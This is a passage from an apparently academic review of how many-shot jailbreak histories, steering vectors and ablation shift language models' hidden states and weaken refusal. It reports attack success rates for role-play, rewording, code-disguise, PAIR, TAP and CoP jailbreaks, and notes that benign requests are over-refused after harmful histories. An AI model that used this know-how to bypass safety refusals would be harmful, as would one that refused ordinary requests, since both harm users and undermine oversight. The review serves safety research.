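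These results are limited as evidence about length because the comparisons of content all began with an instruction that itself pushed the model towards harmful answers. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length. Harmless text may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to the harmful instruction without being enough to undo refusal on its own. This could also help explain why Dai and Patel found that harmless examples placed before harmful ones reduced compliance in two models.

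A long context can impair a model in ways that look like a change in safety. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), AI agents working through multi-step tasks got markedly worse from about 100,000 tokens of padding, and their scores soon approached zero. Such an agent may fail to carry out a harmful task because it can no longer do the task. Long contexts can also make models decline more often. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku declined none of the questions with false premises at 2,000 tokens, but 89.6% of them at 128,000. The model did not decline these questions on safety grounds, but a detector that only looks for refusals could count its responses as safety refusals.

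A short harmless context had little effect in *ALTSTEER* (2026). A score based on the last-token state flagged 93.0% of harmful requests presented alone and 89.5% after one benign exchange on a related topic. This drop is too small to explain the near-total collapse of the probes on DSQwen2-14B, but one exchange is a much weaker test than 16 shots with reasoning traces.

None of these four studies shows how a long harmless history changes hidden states. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from the base version of Gemma-2-27B. As a model processes text, its hidden states trace a path from token to token, and the researchers measured how sharply this path bends. With sequences of words generated by a hidden grid, lengthening the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens made the path straighter in the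 middle layers. Ordinary text also produced straight paths, but shuffling its tokens made them much less straight. The shuffled text had the same length and tokens, so the structure of the text must have contributed to the straightness.

In prompts made of repeated question-and-answer examples, the path became straighter only in the repeated parts of the template. A many-shot history also repeats a template, which is another reason to suspect that some last-token drift comes from the format. Path straightness differs from the drift between two prompts, so the format remains a plausible confound, and nobody has measured the size of its effect in the attack studies.

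Longer reasoning can affect harmful and harmless instructions differently. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured the component of the last-token state along the refusal direction in Qwen3-14B, with reasoning of about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, the component fell for harmful instructions and hardly changed for harmless ones, so the gap between them narrowed along that direction.

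### The comparison a drift study needs

A drift study needs at least four groups: benign and harmful requests after an attack history, and the same requests after a neutral history of equal length and format. Call the attack history $A$ and the neutral one $N$, and let $\mu_h(C)$ and $\mu_b(C)$ be the class means after context $C$. The effect of the attack's content on the gap between the classes is

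$$\big[\mu_h(A) - \mu_b(A)\big] - \big[\mu_h(N) - \mu_b(N)\big]$$

Anything that both histories do to the gap cancels. Measuring the requests with no history as well shows how much of the total drift the neutral history causes. Suppose a frozen probe gives these average scores, with positive scores on the harmful side:

| History | Benign mean | Harmful mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 4 | 6 |
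| Neutral | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Attack | −6 | −2 | 4 |

With the attack history, benign requests move by 4 units and harmful ones by 6. The middle row shows that half of each movement, and half of the narrowing between the two groups, comes from having any such history rather than from the attack itself. Only the attack history moves the average harmful request across the boundary.

A neutral history is hard to choose. A series of harmless questions with helpful answers still shows an assistant that always complies, which may be one reason such examples worked so well for Kim and colleagues. Unrelated prose doesn't show this compliance, but it lacks the turns and speaker markers of a conversation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses more closely matched histories of 100 exchanges on medical questions, written as the model's own, in which 0%,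 75%, 90% or 100% of the answers are harmful and the format and subject stay the same. For reasoning models, the neutral history would also need reasoning traces of similar length.

Refusal rates can't replace the hidden-state measurements in this design. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that a model may fail to refuse because it represents harm less well, or because it no longer acts on a representation that is still intact, and these problems need opposite remedies. Running the 600 requests that Zhou and colleagues used in their projections after an ordinary conversation of matching length would add the two groups missing from their study.

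## Why a shared context pushes different prompts the same way

Benign and harmful requests shift together after a harmful history, and also after a safety prompt, so the cause is probably how models use context in general rather than something specific to attacks. The simplest explanation follows from how attention is computed. Other researchers compare the context to a brief round of fine-tuning, or to evidence about how the assistant behaves, and Zhou and colleagues point to a gap in the training data.

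### One attention head, with and without context

An attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's hidden state. To produce an output for the last token, an attention head compares that token's query with the key of every token so far. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, then averages the values using those weights. Each layer runs many heads side by side and combines their outputs.

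Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the history's keys and values are the same at every layer whether the request that follows is benign or harmful.

Write $q$ for the last token's query, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the key and value of token $j$. The head weights token $j$ in proportion to $w_j = e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. For a context $C$ followed by a request $x$, let

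$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} w_j}{\sum_{j \in C} w_j + \sum_{j \in x} w_j}, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j \in C} w_j}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the context, and $c$ is the weighted average of the context's values. If $o(x)$ is the head's output for the request alone, its output with the context is

$$o(C,x) = (1-\lambda)\,o(x) + \lambda\,c$$

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) and *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) derive this identity for prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors in front of the input. Petrov and colleagues treat ordinary prompts as a special case.

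Subtracting $o(x)$ from both sides gives the shift, $\lambda\,(c - o(x))$, so the context moves the output a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $c$. If benign and harmful requests have the same $\lambda$ and $c$, both classes move towards $c$, and the gap between their means shrinks to $(1-\lambda)$ times its original size.

Suppose the mean output is (−2, 0) for benign requests and (2, 0) for harmful ones. The clean boundary is at a horizontal position of 0, the context average is $c = (-3, 8)$, and half the attention goes to the context.

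| | Benign mean | Harmful mean |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Shift | (−0.5, 4) | (−2.5, 4) |
| With context | (−2.5, 4) | (−0.5, 4) |

The two shifts have a cosine similarity of about 0.91, so they would appear on a map as nearly parallel arrows. The gap between the harmful and benign means falls from 4 to 2. The harmful mean crosses the clean boundary while the benign mean moves further from it, and a new boundary at −1.5 would separate them. This one mechanism reproduces the aligned arrows, the convergence and the one-sided probe failure that Zhou and colleagues reported.

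The classes in this example also remain as easy to separate as before, because the context shrinks the spread within each class by the same factor as the gap between them. A retrained probe would therefore do just as well. A frozen probe would still rank the prompts in the same order, and only its threshold would be wrong.

Whether harmful requests cross the boundary depends on where $c$ lies. A linear score $s$ that is positive on the harmful side obeys the same averaging rule:

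$$s\big(o(C,x)\big) = (1-\lambda)\,s\big(o(x)\big) + \lambda\,s(c)$$

A harmful request can cross only if $s(c)$ is negative, meaning that the context average lies on the benign side. In the example, it crosses once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. A history full of harmful exchanges plausibly lies on the benign side if the model complied in them, because states at the end of a prompt mainly track whether the model will refuse. If the score tracked the subject being discussed, the same history would probably lie on the harmful side.

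Under the same formula, the shift can grow with the number of shots. If each shot receives a quarter as much weight as the request, then $\lambda = N/(N+4)$ after $N$ shots. The harmful mean's horizontal position would be 1.0, 0.3, −0.5, −1.3 and −2.0 after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. These positions are in order and almost evenly spaced, even though each new shot adds less than the one before. The ordered clusters that Chen and colleagues reported in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* could therefore come from an effect that weakens with each added shot.

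### Where the simple picture fails

The weakest assumption is that both classes attend to the context equally. A harmful request may resemble the harmful history more closely and so give it more attention. If $\lambda$ were 0.2 for benign requests and 0.6 for harmful ones in the same example, the means would end up at (−2.2, 1.6) and (−1.0, 4.8). The shifts would still have a cosine similarity of 0.91, because changing $\lambda$ changes only their lengths. But the horizontal gap would fall from 4 to 1.2, while the total distance between the classes would fall only to 3.4. Most of the separation would then be vertical, and a probe fitted on clean prompts would not detect it.

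Such a difference in attention could produce the selective shift that Zhou and colleagues inferred from their probes. It would also fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a conversation reversed the representation of answers on its own topic but not on other topics. Neither study measured how much the model attended to the conversation when processing each kind of question.

Each head in a layer also has its own $\lambda$ and $c$, so the heads that carry the difference between benign and harmful requests may give little weight to the history. The other heads would then add a large common shift, and the gap between benign and harmful requests would stay almost intact.

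The identity is exact for a head in the first layer if we ignore any effect of moving the request to a later position. In deeper layers, the request's tokens already contain information from the context, so the part of the output that comes from them also changes. Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, and the factor $(1-\lambda)$ doesn't apply to any gap already in that state.

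Nonlinear steps can also turn one kind of shift into another, such as a parallel shift into convergence. Many language models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before passing it to the next attention layer or small network. In the earlier cosine example, adding (20, 0) to the states (10, −5) and (10, 5) did not change the distance between them. But after each state is rescaled to length 1, they are 0.89 apart without the shift and 0.33 apart with it, so the shift brings them closer together in the next computation's input.

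### What a prefix can and cannot change

Petrov and colleagues' results bear on how similarly a context should affect different prompts. In the first layer, a prefix reduces a head's attention to every part of the request by the same factor, so it can't change the relative attention among them. When the researchers attached a trained prefix to the first layer of LLaMA, the relative attention over the input stayed the same, and the prefix pushed the output in a constant direction. With longer prefixes, the distribution of attention across the prefix positions was nearly constant whatever the input.

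Under that condition, $c$ would be the same for benign and harmful requests. But training may have shaped these prefixes to attract attention uniformly, and a conversation in ordinary words hasn't been trained that way.

Petrov and colleagues also tested what a prefix can do in a transformer with one layer and one head, which they trained to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix achieved 0%. The head still attended to the smallest numbers first, and no prefix could reverse that order.

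Prefixes worked much better for selecting a task the model could already do. The researchers trained another small model on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so the model performed each about a quarter of the time. With a trained prefix, it performed the intended task correctly 90% to 98% of the time.

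The attention outputs for ten input sequences suggest that a largely common shift was enough to change the model's behaviour. Without a prefix, the outputs were unrelated to the task the model went on to perform. Each prefix moved the outputs for all ten sequences into its own cluster. The model could still process different sequences correctly, so the shift hadn't erased the differences between them.

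With a prefix, a larger model with 40 layers combined two familiar skills, sorting a sequence and then adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on an unfamiliar counting task. A four-layer model reached 92% on that task after a small change to its weights, which used the same number of trained parameters as the prefix.

If large chat models work similarly, a harmful history mostly selects behaviour that the model learned in pre-training. Petrov and colleagues infer from the success of adversarial prompts that alignment methods "just mask the undesirable skills rather than removing them". They did not test safety training, and they say it is unknown how far the limits they found in toy models apply to large ones.

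Petrov and colleagues' claim about fixed attention patterns is also weaker for deep models, since they show that a prefix in one layer can change attention in the next, by amounts that depend on the input. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. They attribute the poor performance of prefix-tuning on these models to a trade-off in which a prefix that is long relative to the input can dominate the output and make it less specific to the input, while a relatively short one has little effect. If the same trade-off holds in a chat model, a given history would shift long requests less than short ones.

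### Context as temporary fine-tuning

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding a context has the same effect on a transformer block as changing its weights. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output at the last token without the context, and $a_C$ its output with the context. The small network that follows begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix $W$. The researchers ask what change $\Delta W$ would make the output without context produce the same result as the output with it, so that $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. The smallest such change is

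$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $a$ gives $W(a_C - a)$, the required difference. The matrix has rank one, so it can move the result only along a single direction. This version leaves out the connection that carries the earlier hidden state around the block. With that connection, the context is equivalent to a change in the weights plus an added vector.

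The equivalence is exact, but it redescribes the shift and doesn't identify a second cause. For a single head, $a_C - a = \lambda(c - a)$, so the weight change moves the result by $\lambda W(c - a)$, which is the shift from the attention formula multiplied by $W$.

The weight change also depends on $a$, and therefore on the request, so a history corresponds to a slightly different altered model for each request. But Dherin and colleagues found that a single fixed change could approximate many of these weight changes. They fitted it on up to 100 inputs to a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and with enough inputs it also worked well on new ones. This supports the idea that a context has a largely shared effect, but only for a simple numerical task.

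Adding the context one token at a time produces a sequence of weight changes. Dherin and colleagues write this sequence as gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. They point out that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way with a suitable loss. The form alone therefore doesn't show that a model learns from the examples in its context the way it would in training.

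Experiments provide some evidence that context can affect a model much as fine-tuning does. In a transformer trained on linear regression, processing examples in context and fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error similarly, and the corresponding weight changes pointed in similar directions. The changes added by successive examples also shrank towards zero as the context grew.

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to many-shot attacks. Let $Z(x)$ be the hidden state for request $x$, let $J(x)$ describe how that state responds to small changes in the weights, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful example $i$. Their approximation for the drift after $N$ examples is

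$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x)\,g_i$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. They present this as proof that processing the examples moves the hidden state as fine-tuning on them would. But the derivation begins by defining the new hidden state as the one that a fine-tuning step would produce, then works out what that step does to first order. It doesn't show that adding examples to the context produces that step.

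The formula is still useful for asking when benign and harmful requests would move alike. The examples determine one weight change, $u = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i$, which is the same for every request. The class-specific shift is then

$$\Delta_h - \Delta_b \approx \big(\bar J_h - \bar J_b\big)\,u$$

where $\bar J_h$ and $\bar J_b$ are the average responses of the harmful and benign states. The classes shift in parallel if their states respond alike to this weight change. That is plausible when most of what determines the response is common to both, such as the chat format and the final template token. A change that acts mainly on the component distinguishing the classes would instead make them converge or separate.

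The formula does not explain why attacks strengthen with the number of shots, although Chen and colleagues describe the drift as cumulative. If the examples have similar gradients, dividing their sum by $N$ gives the gradient of one example, so sixteen shots would move the hidden state no further than one. Varied gradients would not increase the shift either, because their differences cancel in the average.

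Letting $\eta$ increase with $N$ would restore growth, but the growth would then come from a quantity the derivation doesn't explain. Removing the division would make 16 similar examples move the state 16 times as far as one, which might be too far for an approximation that assumes small changes. The attention formula gives a more concrete source of growth, because a longer history takes a larger share of the attention.

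### More shots as more evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat the examples in a context as evidence about how the model should answer. The hypothesis that it should answer as a psychopath would, for example, starts with low odds, and each such answer in the context raises them. The researchers also steered the model's hidden states, and they treat this steering as a change in the starting odds.

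With $N$ examples and steering of strength $m$, their formula for the logarithm of the odds is

$$\log \text{odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the starting value and $a$ sets the effect of steering. $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less. (This $\alpha$ is not the exponent in Anil and colleagues' power law.) The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, at

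$$N^{*} = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the probability of the behaviour is about 1% after one example, 5% after 4, 50% after 16 and 99.8% after 64. A steering push that adds 3 to the log odds would reduce the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked whether the model would make particular statements, with each question written to reveal one of five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. "Yes" revealed the trait in half the questions and "no" in the other half, so a general tendency to say yes wouldn't have produced the result. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Predicted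 and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

The fit is close, but it applies to average answers to questions with two possible replies. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and beyond a certain strength it no longer had the predicted effect. In some other models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. When scaled to equal length, steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples worked less well than those computed from single questions. The researchers could not explain this result, which casts some doubt on the idea that examples and steering act on the same simple quantity.

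Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, also describe prompting in terms of probability. A network trained on many tasks can behave as if it were inferring which task it faces, and a good prompt supplies the evidence it needs. They argue that no prompt is enough for some target tasks, which require changing the weights. Petrov and colleagues similarly conclude that a prefix can select existing skills more easily than it can create new ones.

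The evidence account could explain why the states of benign requests move at all. A history of harmful compliance is evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. The term $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ doesn't depend on the next request, so it would push benign and harmful states equally far along a direction that represents the kind of assistant. This push would change the reply to a harmful request, but an assistant that complies with everything and one that refuses only harmful requests would both answer a benign one. Safety instructions could push both kinds of state in the opposite direction. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to answers, not to measured drift, so this extension to hidden states is still a hypothesis.

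### Histories that were rare in training

Zhou and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a lack of similar conversations in training. They note that, according to public descriptions, the data used to train reasoning models to follow instructions consist mostly of single requests without example exchanges. A model trained this way would have had little practice in ignoring a long history with harmful reasoning in the assistant's turns.

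Their training experiments give this explanation some support. They fine-tuned DSQwen2-14B on a mixture of harmful and benign requests with appropriate responses, then repeated the training with counter-aligned histories placed before half the requests. Under the 16-shot attack, 10.75% of the final answers to harmful requests were safe after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, compared with 56.75% after training with the histories, even though those histories had only 4 shots.

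Training against an attack therefore helps, but it could help regardless of why the attack originally worked, so the improvement doesn't establish that rarity was the cause. A more informative test would vary how often harmless example conversations appear in training and then measure how far a harmful history moves the hidden states.

Rarity also can't explain the direction of the shift. The answers-only baseline used a conversation format that would have been similarly unusual in training, yet it made the models safer on average. Rarity can explain why a model hasn't learned to resist a history, but something else, such as attention or accumulated evidence, must determine which way the history pushes.

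### Observations that tell the accounts apart

In their simplest forms, the four accounts differ most in their predictions about what happens to the gap between the classes and how the effect grows.

| Account | Benign and harmful shifts | Gap between classes | Growth with shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Towards the same point | Shrinks | Levels off |
| Temporary fine-tuning | Alike if both classes respond alike to the weight change | May shrink, widen or stay the same | None with averaged gradients |
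| Accumulated evidence | Equal, along one direction | Stays the same | Slows but doesn't level off |
| Rare in training | No particular direction | No particular change | Not specified, but training on such histories should weaken the effect |

With up to 16 shots, the attention and evidence accounts can be almost impossible to tell apart from growth alone. The next table shows the size of each effect relative to one shot, using the example values above.

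| Quantity | 1 shot | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summed gradients | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| Attention share, $N/(N+4)$ | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Evidence, $N^{0.5}$ | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

Both curves reach 4.0 at 16 shots, then separate widely. Measuring drift at several hundred shots would therefore be much more informative than taking more measurements between 1 and 16. The numbers depend on the example values, and a real model with many heads and layers could follow a less regular curve.

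Behavioural results favour different accounts. In two of Dai and Patel's models, placing harmless examples before harmful ones reduced compliance with harmful requests. The attention account predicts this, because the harmless examples take some of the attention weight and change the context average. A simple evidence account, in which an assistant either always complies or refuses harmful requests, predicts no effect, because both kinds of assistant would answer the harmless examples.

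The weakness of Zhou and colleagues' single-message baseline fits the evidence account better, because bad answers quoted by a user are weak evidence of how the assistant itself behaves. The result is also compatible with the attention account, since different speaker markers produce different keys and values, but it doesn't follow from that account. Bullwinkel and colleagues' multi-turn attack generally still worked when they merged the earlier turns into one user message, so speaker markers can't be decisive in every case under either account.

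The evidence account does not easily explain over-refusal. The average refusal rate for benign requests stopped rising after 4 shots, at about 40%, but accumulating evidence should have pushed it higher. An effect that levels off would fit better, though it would have to level off much earlier than it did in the experiment with harmful requests.

The apparently parallel shifts under the weaker baselines count against the simplest attention account, in which any context that attracts attention should narrow the gap. They would be compatible with it if the context mostly affected heads that don't distinguish benign from harmful requests. The plots are too imprecise to settle this, but a researcher might be able to settle it from the recorded hidden states by comparing each prompt's drift with its clean state. In a purely parallel shift, the drift would be the same wherever the prompt started.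 Under the attention formula, prompts that start further from $c$ move further towards it, even within the same class. A weight change could produce a different relationship in each direction. Fine-tuning the model on the same harmful exchanges would show whether the resulting drift resembles the one that the history causes.

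## Changing hidden states directly to find out which shift matters

A harmful history changes many things inside a model at once, and a projection can't show which of those changes affect the reply. Researchers can test a suspected cause by editing the hidden state directly and leaving the text unchanged. Their results show that a shift applied to every prompt can by itself weaken refusal, but the effect depends heavily on the shift's direction.

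### Adding a vector and removing a component

Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the hidden state while the model runs. Ablation removes the state's component along a unit direction $\hat r$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. Because the prompt and the weights stay the same, any change in the reply must come from the edit. But the edit may not work for the reason the researchers expected, since a large enough edit in almost any direction can garble a model's output. Good experiments therefore test a random direction for comparison and check that replies to benign requests still make sense.

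Steering adds the same fixed vector to every prompt's hidden state, so it produces a parallel shift at that layer. Ablation sets every prompt's component along $\hat r$ to zero, so prompts shift by different amounts and the classes converge completely in that direction. Suppose benign prompts average 2 along $\hat r$, harmful prompts average 12, and the model refuses above 7. Steering by −6 moves the averages to −4 and 6, which keeps the gap of 10 but puts the average harmful prompt below the threshold. Ablation moves both averages to 0, which removes the gap.

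Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by ablation and produced it by adding a fixed vector to the hidden states. Adding the same vector to benign and harmful inputs' states shifts them in parallel, so a parallel shift can change a model's behaviour without first bringing the two classes together. The shift may not stay parallel once later layers rescale the states.

### One vector added to every prompt

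*Steering Externalities* (February 2026) comes close to testing a pure common shift. The researchers steered three chat models to make them more useful, as a developer might, and then measured the effect on safety.

Compliance steering used 100 benign instructions, each paired with a refusal and a compliant reply. It added a vector at nine layers along the direction that separated the two kinds of reply. JSON steering used the average change in the hidden state when a prompt also asked for JSON, a structured text format that programs can read.

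Only compliance steering adds the same vector to every prompt. JSON steering adjusts its strength so that every state has the same component along the JSON direction. This removes any difference between benign and harmful prompts in that direction, as ablation would.

Both methods weakened refusal, even though the researchers built the vectors only from benign requests. With no jailbreak, compliance steering raised the share of HarmBench requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%. JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering also helped three automated attacks that rewrite a harmful request until the model answers it. The table gives the attacks' success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

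| Attack | Requests tested | No steering | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The increases from JSON steering under PAIR and TAP amount to only two and three requests, so the CoP result is much stronger evidence.

The researchers also made a t-SNE map of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's states at layer 30 and drew a straight line between the harmful and harmless prompts. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts across the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. But a line on a t-SNE map isn't the boundary between the two groups in the full space, and the researchers call it illustrative.

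Crossing the line was also a poor guide to behaviour. Compliance steering and JSON steering moved nearly equal shares of prompts across it, but they had very different effects on refusals. On harmful requests from another collection, SorryBench, compliance steering lowered the same model's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering lowered it only to 83%. The map also leaves out steered benign prompts, so it can't show whether benign and harmful prompts stayed separated after steering.

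The steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of the reply. Steering probably works largely by changing whether the reply opens with a refusal.

### Which part of a common shift matters

A common shift can also make a model safer. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness to experience. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

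Li and colleagues then compared each vector with the model's refusal direction. Vectors pointing partly against that direction tended to help the attack, while those pointing partly along it tended to hinder the attack. In five of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on one attack, but it explained almost none in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. When the overlapping part was removed from the vectors, they affected attack success less, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

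This may help explain why the size of a common shift is a poor guide to its effect. A shift of 20 units at right angles to the refusal direction might leave refusal almost unchanged. If a shift of the same size had a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction, most of the movement would still be perpendicular to that direction, but every state would also move 6 units against refusal. That would be enough to take the average harmful prompt in the earlier example below the threshold.

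A small follow-up experiment in *Steering Externalities* also suggests that the direction of the shift is the important factor. It used a vector built from benign instructions paired with compliance and harmful requests paired with refusal. With this vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 5% of direct HarmBench requests, compared with 4% without steering and 36% with compliance steering. But refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 1%, so the vector may have had very little effect overall.

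### Pushing every prompt towards refusal

A common shift towards refusal should also affect both benign and harmful inputs. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using 11 directions in three chat models. Each direction came from a different kind of refusal or non-compliance, such as refusing hate speech, declining a task the model can't do, or asking for missing information. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and some close to zero.

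Steering more strongly along each direction tested made the model refuse both harmful and benign prompts more often, until both refusal rates approached 100%. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification.

The 200 test prompts were split equally among harmful prompts the model had refused, harmful prompts it had answered, benign prompts it had refused and benign prompts it had answered. The test was unusually hard because the unsteered model had got half of these prompts wrong. The trade-off would probably be milder on ordinary requests, most of which the model already handles correctly.

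The parallel rise is still what we would expect from a common shift. Adding one vector to benign and harmful states moves both in the same direction at the layer where it is added, whereas a context can move them in opposite directions, as Zheng and colleagues showed with the safety prompts they tuned.

Different directions can all produce refusal when added, but ablation showed that they aren't interchangeable. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared. The model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

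### Registering harm and deciding to refuse

An attack might stop a model from representing a request as harmful, or it might leave that representation intact but stop it from leading to refusal. Zhao and colleagues could tell these apart because they had found that hidden states mainly track harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt. When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request usually still resembled those for other harmful requests.

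They then steered benign requests along the harmfulness and refusal directions. Llama-3-8B refused up to 94% of these requests when steered along the harmfulness direction, and up to 100% when steered along the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. Both could cause refusal, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the directions represented different things.

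To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the researchers had the model answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether each request could cause harm. A stronger harm signal should produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No". In Qwen2-7B, shifting the hidden states of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but shifting them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful requests, shifting the hidden states against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but shifting them against the refusal direction did not.

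The experiment is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the judgement of harm unchanged. That direction may directly make words such as "No" more likely, which could hide a smaller change in the judgement.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that uses the hidden states at the end of the request. It labels a prompt harmful if the prompt's states are, on average across layers, more similar to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks that the detector still labelled harmful.

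| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasive rewording | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

In most of these combinations, the harm signal was usually still present when the model failed to refuse. Persuasive rewording hid the signal more often, as did templates in Qwen2-7B. Fine-tuning on up to 400 examples of harmful compliance left the signal nearly unchanged, even though the model began answering harmful requests.

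Zhou and colleagues measured only the last-token state, which mainly tracks refusal. Their frozen probes could therefore have stopped detecting harmful prompts because the refusal signal fell, even though the harm signal remained. Measuring the state at the end of the request, with and without the history, would test this. Zhao and colleagues didn't include a many-shot attack, so their results can't show whether this happened.

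### Where the two signals separate

How easily the harm and refusal signals can change independently depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated the cosine similarity between the two directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked around layer 12, fell through the later layers, and was close to zero at layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed between about 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network. In Llama, drift near layer 12 would therefore move both signals together, while drift at layer 27 could change either with little effect on the other.

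At layer 27 in Llama, three kinds of successful jailbreak produced three different combinations:

| Attack | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Repeated rewording | Suppressed | Present |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Rewording succeeded even though the refusal signal was present, so a strong projection along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. The pattern was less distinct in Qwen, where role-play and rewording both left moderate to high signals along both directions.

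Chua and colleagues then examined the first 32 tokens of the replies. The harm signal was strong again during role-play and rewording attacks, and moderate when the request was disguised as code. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. Their training method, HARC, links that recognition to refusal.

That conclusion may go too far. The researchers plotted each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find. The hidden state at a token in the middle of harmful text may also resemble states from other harmful text because of the words already written. Kwon found that a harm projection similarly depended on the text being read, and changed with forced openings. In these attacks, whatever signal returned wasn't enough to stop the reply.

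### A shift towards compliance in later layers

A model might also compute a refusal signal but fail to act on it. Zhong and Li tested this in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) by steering two models towards a "compliant persona". They found the steering direction by comparing hidden states under instructions to answer everything fully with those under instructions to withhold information. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rates on 313 harmful requests.

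| Edits to the hidden state | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Same persona, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Same persona, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Same persona, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Same persona, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
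| Same persona, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Adding the refusal vector at early layers barely helped, while adding it at later layers restored some refusals. Zhong and Li infer that persona acts as a gate, controlling whether an existing refusal signal reaches the reply. The best evidence is that removing the persona vector at layer 22 restored most refusals, while removing a random direction restored none. Removing the persona vector at layer 20 is less informative because the researchers had just added it at that layer.

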